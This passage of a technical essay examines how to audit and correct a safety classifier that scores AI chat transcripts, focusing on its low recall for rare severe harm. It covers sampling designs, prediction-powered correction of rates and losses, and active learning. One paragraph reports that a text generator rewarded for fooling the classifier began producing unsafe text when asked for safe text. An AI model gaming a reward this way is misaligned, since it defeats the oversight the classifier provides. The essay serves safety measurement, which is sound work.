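The audit is of little use for detecting severe harm. It has a 63% chance of finding no severe cases. Even if it finds none in 1,000 labels, the rate could be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound), or about 295 missed severe cases in the pool.

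People would need to read about 6,600 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. They would find only about three on average, which is too few to measure recall. The classifier flagged five severe cases, so finding three misses would lead to an estimate of 45 misses in total and the correct recall of 10%. Finding one would give a recall estimate of 25%, and finding six would give 5%.

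Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical data. In their example with 500 patients, five patients with normal scans turned out to have the disease, and the corrected recall was 57%. It would have been 87% with one such patient and 100% with none. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

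They then simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people and a true AUROC of 0.750, in which 10% of people got the definitive test and those with higher scores were more likely to get it. The corrected AUROC was close to 0.750 on average, but 95% of the results fell between 0.577 and 0.860. Testing more people did not necessarily reduce this spread. When 60% of people got the definitive test but almost none of them had low scores, the results were about as scattered (0.552 to 0.819). When only 10% were tested but more of the tests went to people with low scores, the range narrowed to 0.677 to 0.820.

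### Using the scores to choose what to audit

Since 99.7% of the unflagged transcripts are safe, a developer may want to focus the audit on those with the highest scores. Stratified sampling allows this by dividing the pool by score, sampling each group at its own rate, and weighting the results by group size. The confidence cut-off from earlier is a natural place to divide the pool. Of the unflagged transcripts, 90,000 score 0.05 or less, and 170 of these are harmful, including 40 severe cases. The other 8,770 contain 95 harmful transcripts, including five severe ones. The table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 labels. Its last column gives the standard error of the estimated number of misses (the true number is 265).

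| Audit | Harmful found, on average | Chance of no severe case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | 63% | 160 |
| 500 from each group | 6.4 | 60% | 180 |
| 190 higher-scoring, 810 lower-scoring | 3.6 | 63% | 150 |
| Higher-scoring group only | 10.8 | 55% | No estimate possible |

Auditing the higher-scoring group helps collect more harmful examples but is a poor way to count misses, because most misses have low scores. With 500 labels per group, each harmful transcript found in the lower group stands for 180 others. The split in the third row is about the best possible for counting misses, and it hardly improves on a random sample.

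Score-weighted sampling makes each transcript's chance of selection proportional to its score. Suppose the scores are calibrated on the unflagged pool as a whole, so that they add up to 265, but each of the 45 missed severe cases has a score of 0.0005. An audit of 1,000 transcripts would then have a 92% chance of finding none of them, compared with 63% for a random audit. If it did find one, that case would count as 530 misses in the estimate.

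No method that relies on the classifier's own scores can avoid this blind spot. The developer could select low-scoring transcripts by some other signal, such as their topic or a later ban on the user's account, if that signal doesn't fail on the same cases. Otherwise, somebody has to read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts.

### An audit of flagged documents

An audit from August 2026 shows how easily results on flagged material can be mistaken for evidence about missed cases. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a language model values while it was still learning from ordinary text. They used an existing safety classifier to score its training documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then had another model write short reflections for every document that scored 3 or more.

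Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the flagged documents to check the classifier. Of 975 documents that the classifier had labeled severe, Claude agreed on only 2.7%, or about 26, and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and spam. In a second sample of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, Claude rated only three as severe.

This is good evidence that the classifier's precision is low, at least by Claude's standards. No human rescored the documents, so if Claude underrates some kinds of severe text, the true precision is higher. Low precision did little damage here because a false alarm only meant that a harmless document received a reflection, and the researchers had chosen a threshold that favoured coverage.

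The classifier had underrated only 0.3% of the documents in the second sample, but this figure doesn't measure misses, because all of those documents had scored high enough to be flagged. The researchers audited nothing that scored below 3, which is about 95% of all documents, and they state that the audit doesn't measure false negatives in that range.

The classifier gave 1.0% of documents a score of 5 and 3.7% a score of 3 or 4. If Claude's ratings are right, the severe documents above the threshold make up about 0.04% of the collection (2.7% of 1.0%, plus 0.3% of 3.7%). If one in 2,500 of the documents below the threshold were also severe, the classifier would be missing about half of all severe documents. A random audit of 1,000 documents from below the threshold would have a 67% chance of finding none of them.

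### Averages over kinds of harm

AUROC can hide severe cases just as accuracy and F1 can. For all harm together, it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.99 on overt harm and 0.90 on disguised harm, but only 0.30 on severe harm, so that it usually ranks severe cases below safe transcripts. In the running example,

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.93

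Ranking the severe cases perfectly would raise this only to 0.97.

Schubert and colleagues trained separate models to recognize different forms of acute coronary syndrome, in which blood flow to the heart suddenly drops, and applied them to the patients who had not had the invasive test. With the model for blocked arteries, which often show up on an ECG, the rate of serious heart problems rose from 2.7% in the tenth of patients with the lowest scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. With the model for unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. A model trained on the combined diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.517, and the patients at greatest risk had either very low or very high scores. The combined model's AUROC was visibly poor because unstable angina was the most common form in the training data, whereas a rare kind of harm would barely have changed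 it.

Reporting recall separately for each kind of harm requires enough test cases of each. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 harmful cases are enough for a 95% chance of measuring recall to within 1 percentage point, and about 184 are enough to measure it to within 10 points. Severe cases are 0.05% of transcripts, so a random sample would need nearly 370,000 transcripts to contain 184 of them. These figures are conservative because the inequality holds for any true recall. If recall is near 10%, about 35 severe cases would be enough to measure it to within 10 points, but finding them would still mean labelling some 70,000 random transcripts.

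Having few severe cases also makes it hard to choose between versions of a classifier using a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept aside for that purpose. A validation set of 10,000 random transcripts contains about five severe cases. If one version has a recall of 10% on severe harm and another has 30%, and their errors are independent, the better version will catch more of the five only 66% of the time. They will tie 24% of the time, and the worse version will catch more 10% of the time.

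## Using human labels to correct the classifier

People can label only a small share of the transcripts, but if they pick that share at random, their labels show how far off the pseudo-labels are on average. The developer can subtract that average error from an estimate, or from the training loss, and still use all the pseudo-labels.

### Correcting the estimated harm rate

The simplest use is to estimate what share of the transcripts is harmful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned an old technique from survey sampling into a general method for combining a few true labels with many predictions. For a rate, it is

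corrected rate = share flagged in the pool − classifier's average error on the human-labelled cases

A false alarm counts as an error of +1 and a miss as −1. In the running example, the classifier flags 1.23% of the pool. If people label 5,000 random transcripts, they will find about 25 false alarms and 13 misses on average. The classifier therefore flags about 11.5 too many transcripts, or 0.23% of the 5,000. Subtracting this from 1.23% gives a corrected rate of 1.00%, which is the true rate.

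Estimates from individual samples will vary around that figure. The classifier is wrong on 0.76% of transcripts, so the standard error is about √(0.0076 / 5,000), or 0.12 percentage points. With 5,000 human labels and no classifier, the standard error would be √(0.0099 / 5,000), or 0.14 points. Adding the pseudo-labels therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 1,500 human labels would. The gain is small because the classifier makes 760 errors, compared with only 1,000 harmful transcripts in total.

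*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the human labels to calibrate the predictions before averaging them. In the example, each flagged transcript would count as 0.60 and each unflagged one as 0.0027, because those are the shares of each group that people find harmful. The average is still 1.00%, and the standard error falls to about 0.11 points.

None of this helps much with severe harm, because 5,000 random transcripts contain only 2.5 severe cases on average. Even if the classifier had a separate output for severe harm, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, against a true rate of only 0.05%.

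### The corrected training loss

Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't fear the unlabelled*, and Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same subtraction to training. Apart from small differences in weighting, both use

corrected loss = loss on human labels + λ × (pseudo-label loss on the pool − pseudo-label loss on the human-labelled cases)

Each loss is an average. The last term is computed on the transcripts that people have already labelled, but with the teacher's labels instead of the human ones. If those transcripts are a random sample of the pool, the two pseudo-label losses have the same expected value, however bad the teacher is, so they cancel on average and leave the loss on human labels.

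The pseudo-labels still help because they reduce noise. If the human-labelled sample happens to contain unusually difficult transcripts, both of its losses will probably be too high, and the subtraction removes part of the excess. Schmutz and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of λ,

variance = (1 − unlabelled share × ρ²) × variance with human labels alone

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of loss. They couldn't estimate the best λ well from a few labels. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, adjust it at every training step instead, lowering it when the pseudo-labels add more noise than they remove.

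The gradient from the earlier training step, p − t, shows where the correction comes from. With λ at 1, the two terms for a human-labelled transcript add up to

(p − human label) − (p − pseudo-label) = pseudo-label − human label

If the two labels agree, the result is zero. If people label a transcript "harmful" and the teacher labelled it "safe", the result is −1, which pushes the score upwards at full strength, whatever its current value. In the running example, the whole correction comes from the about 38 transcripts on which people and the teacher disagree, and each counts 20 times as much as a transcript in the pool.

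Suppose again that the 50 severe cases are isolated and all get the same score. Their pseudo-labels are "safe" for 45 and "harmful" for 5, so ordinary self-training settles at a score of 0.10. If the human sample contains *k* of the 45 misses, training with the corrected loss settles at a score of (5 + 20*k*) / 50.

| Severe misses in the human sample | Probability | Score of the severe cases |
|---|---|---|
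| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.90 |
| 3 or more | 39% | Keeps rising towards 1 |

The correction is much stronger than replacing two wrong pseudo-labels with human ones and counting every transcript once, which would raise the score only to 0.14. The method is also unbiased, since the formula averages 1 over all possible samples. But a developer has only one sample, and with 1,000 human labels instead of 5,000, there is a 64% chance that it provides no correction. If the 50 cases were five unrelated kinds of harm with ten cases each, any one kind would have about a 63% chance of going uncorrected even with 5,000 labels.

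In the last row of the table, nothing balances the upward push, so training could keep raising the scores of severe cases and of any safe transcripts that resemble them. This may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found training directly on the corrected loss unstable. They instead raised the correction's weight gradually from near zero to 1 during training.

### When the two terms do not cancel

The cancellation depends on choosing the transcripts for human labeling at random. Suppose people read only the 1,230 flagged transcripts. They would find 495 false alarms and no misses, an average error of about 40%. The "corrected" harm rate would be 1.23% − 40%, or about −39%, which is impossible. Seed sets from keyword searches have the same problem, because the teacher's errors on them differ from its errors on the pool.

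Zhu and colleagues propose weighting each human-labelled case by how common such cases are in the pool compared with the labelled set. The expected loss is then correct if either the weights are right or the teacher's labels give the right loss on average, which is why they call the method doubly robust. In the example, the teacher is wrong on 90% of severe harm cases, so getting the correct expected loss for them would depend on the weights being right.

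The terms also fail to cancel if the teacher trained on the same human labels that are used to correct it. Having fitted those labels, it will make fewer mistakes on those transcripts than on the pool, so the correction will be too small. This is usual in self-training, where the seed labels train the first classifier. Zhu and colleagues suggest using one part of the human labels to train the teacher and another to correct it, but that leaves even fewer severe cases for each purpose.

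The correction assumes that human labels are right. If annotators make the same mistake as the teacher, such as labeling a disguised threat as ordinary conversation, the correction for that example will be zero.

### Tests on classes the teacher gets wrong

Schmutz and colleagues tested the correction on image sets, including a set of skin photographs with one dominant class. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over all classes for the skin photographs, and accuracy on the worst class for the other two sets.

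| Test | Human labels only | With pseudo-labels | With corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, 1,000 labels | 26.9% | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 70.1% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 28.0% | 23.0% | 31.0% |

On the skin photographs and on CIFAR-100, ordinary pseudo-labelling was worse than ignoring the unlabelled data, and the correction reversed this drop in performance. The last two rows make the correction look somewhat better than it is, because the baseline there is a version of FixMatch that also distorts the labelled images. The original FixMatch reached 86.9% and 29.0% on the worst classes without any correction.

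Zhu and colleagues detected objects in laser scans of streets, with human labels for a sixteenth of the data. Ordinary pseudo-labels lowered the precision score for traffic cones from 4.4% to 4.0%, and the corrected loss raised it to 4.5%. For trailers, ordinary pseudo-labels scored 5.7% and the corrected loss 5.2%. Ordinary pseudo-labels also did better overall when a quarter of the data was labelled.

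Shoham and colleagues come closest to testing the problem of a neglected kind of harm, because they deliberately used teachers that did badly on one group. In one test, the teacher had learned from clean photographs, while all the dogs, cats and deer in the new data were distorted. Their corrected method was the most accurate on the distorted animals and about as good as the others on the rest. But those animals were three of the ten classes, so a random sample of labels would contain many of them. Severe cases are only one transcript in 2,000, so a random sample of transcripts would contain far fewer.

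### Accepting some bias

More pseudo-labels can't remove all the noise from an unbiased method. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that its variance has a floor of *S/n*, where *n* is the number of human labels and *S* is the part of the variation in the human-label gradients that pseudo-labels can't predict. They propose keeping some of the teacher's bias in exchange for less noise. With very many pseudo-labels, the best share of the bias to remove is

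a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where *B* is the size of the bias. They estimate the trade-off during training and report better results than unbiased methods when training reward models and language models with few human labels.

For a rare harm, this trade-off can leave much of the mistake in place. Suppose a developer uses this method to estimate the rate of severe harm from 1,000 human labels, again with a separate output that catches five of the 50 cases. Then *B* is 0.045 percentage points and *a* is about 0.31. The estimate would average 0.019%, compared with a true rate of 0.05%. It would have a smaller squared error than the unbiased estimate, but a developer who worries mainly about underestimating severe harm might prefer the unbiased estimate, even though it is noisier.

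### Active learning at OpenAI

Both problems would shrink if people labelled more severe cases, which means choosing transcripts deliberately. In active learning, the current classifier helps to decide what people label next. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier, which scores text for eight categories of undesired content. The classifier scored a large random batch of real traffic, and the team chose texts for labelling in three ways:

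- at random
- from those that scored above a cut-off for some category
- from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain (uncertainty sampling)

They compared this mixture with purely random selection over three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts, had about 2,000 labelled and retrained the classifier.

| Category | Random selection | OpenAI's mixture |
|---|---|---|
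| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | About 40% |

At these rates, 2,000 labels would include about 13 examples of threatening hate instead of fewer than one. The classifier improved more on every category than with random selection. However, the validation set had only about 5,500 texts from real traffic. If the team drew them at random, only about two contained threatening hate.

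The gain comes from texts that the classifier already scores fairly high. In the running example, 40 of the 45 missed severe cases score 0.05 or less, so neither the cut-off nor uncertainty sampling would select them. Only the random part of the mixture can reach them. If a third of the 2,000 labels in each round went to random texts, people would find one of those 40 cases about every four rounds.

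OpenAI's quality checks have a similar limit. For each category, auditors reread ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. This catches annotators' mistakes efficiently but misses texts that both the annotator and the classifier wrongly considered safe.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples content from an online platform every day. The sampling is weighted, as in the audits described earlier, and favours risky and widely viewed items. A language model labels the sample, and the team checks the model against a set of trusted labels. This check could still miss any kind of harm that is absent from the trusted set.

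### Finding confident misses

Once people have found one severe case, they can search for others like it. This suits the isolated group on which self-training fails, because its members resemble one another. A random sample of 5,000 transcripts has a 92% chance of containing at least one of the 50 severe cases. One case may be too few to correct the loss, but it is enough to start a search. The similarity measure should come from a different model, for the reason given earlier. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) applies a related method from civil litigation to content moderation. Reviewers read the most likely matches first, and a model reranks the rest after each batch. This method can find many cases of a known kind of harm, but it doesn't direct reviewers to unknown kinds.

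Diversity sampling doesn't need a first example. The developer groups similar transcripts and has people label some from every group. If the severe cases formed one of 1,000 groups, labeling one transcript from each group would be certain to include a severe case, while a random sample of 1,000 would have a 39% chance. This advantage disappears if the model that groups the transcripts puts severe cases in with ordinary conversations. OpenAI's team hadn't tried full diversity sampling because of the computation it requires, though they did limit how far common types of text could dominate the selection.

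Experts can also write cases that have never appeared in the traffic. Ilin and colleagues start from a list of risks defined by experts, have people write examples of each, including borderline ones, and use language models to produce variations. When some categories stayed scarce after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples and people label them, which improved the classifier. But performance fell when OpenAI added a much larger set of generated texts and labelled them according to the prompts used to generate them.

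Ilin and colleagues also had wrong labels in their data. They rewarded a model for writing examples that the classifier got wrong, and the model began to produce unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text. When selecting examples to train the generator, they discard the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors. Like the small-loss rule in co-teaching, this could remove correctly labelled severe cases, including those that experts wrote to correct the classifier.

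Reports from users, victims or outside researchers don't depend on the classifier's scores, but they do depend on someone noticing the harm and wanting to report it. A user who got help planning an attack won't submit a report.

| Where to look | What it needs | Misses it is unlikely to find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Many human labels | Kinds of harm too rare to appear in the sample |
| Highest scores | A working classifier | Anything it scores low |
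| Uncertainty sampling | Scores that reflect real doubt | Confident misses |
| Search from known cases | One example and a separate similarity model | Kinds of harm nobody has found yet |
| Diversity sampling | A model that groups harmful texts apart from safe ones | Harm that looks like ordinary conversation |
| Expert-written cases | People who know the harm well | Harms and wordings they don't think of |
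| Outside reports | Someone able and willing to report | Harm that nobody notices or that the user wanted |

The developer has to keep cases found by a targeted search separate from the random sample. If people found all 45 missed severe cases and the developer replaced their pseudo-labels, every label in that group would be correct. But if the developer added those cases to the 5,000 random ones and corrected the harm rate as before, the estimate would rise from 1.0% to about 1.9%. Each added case would also count about 20 times in the corrected loss.
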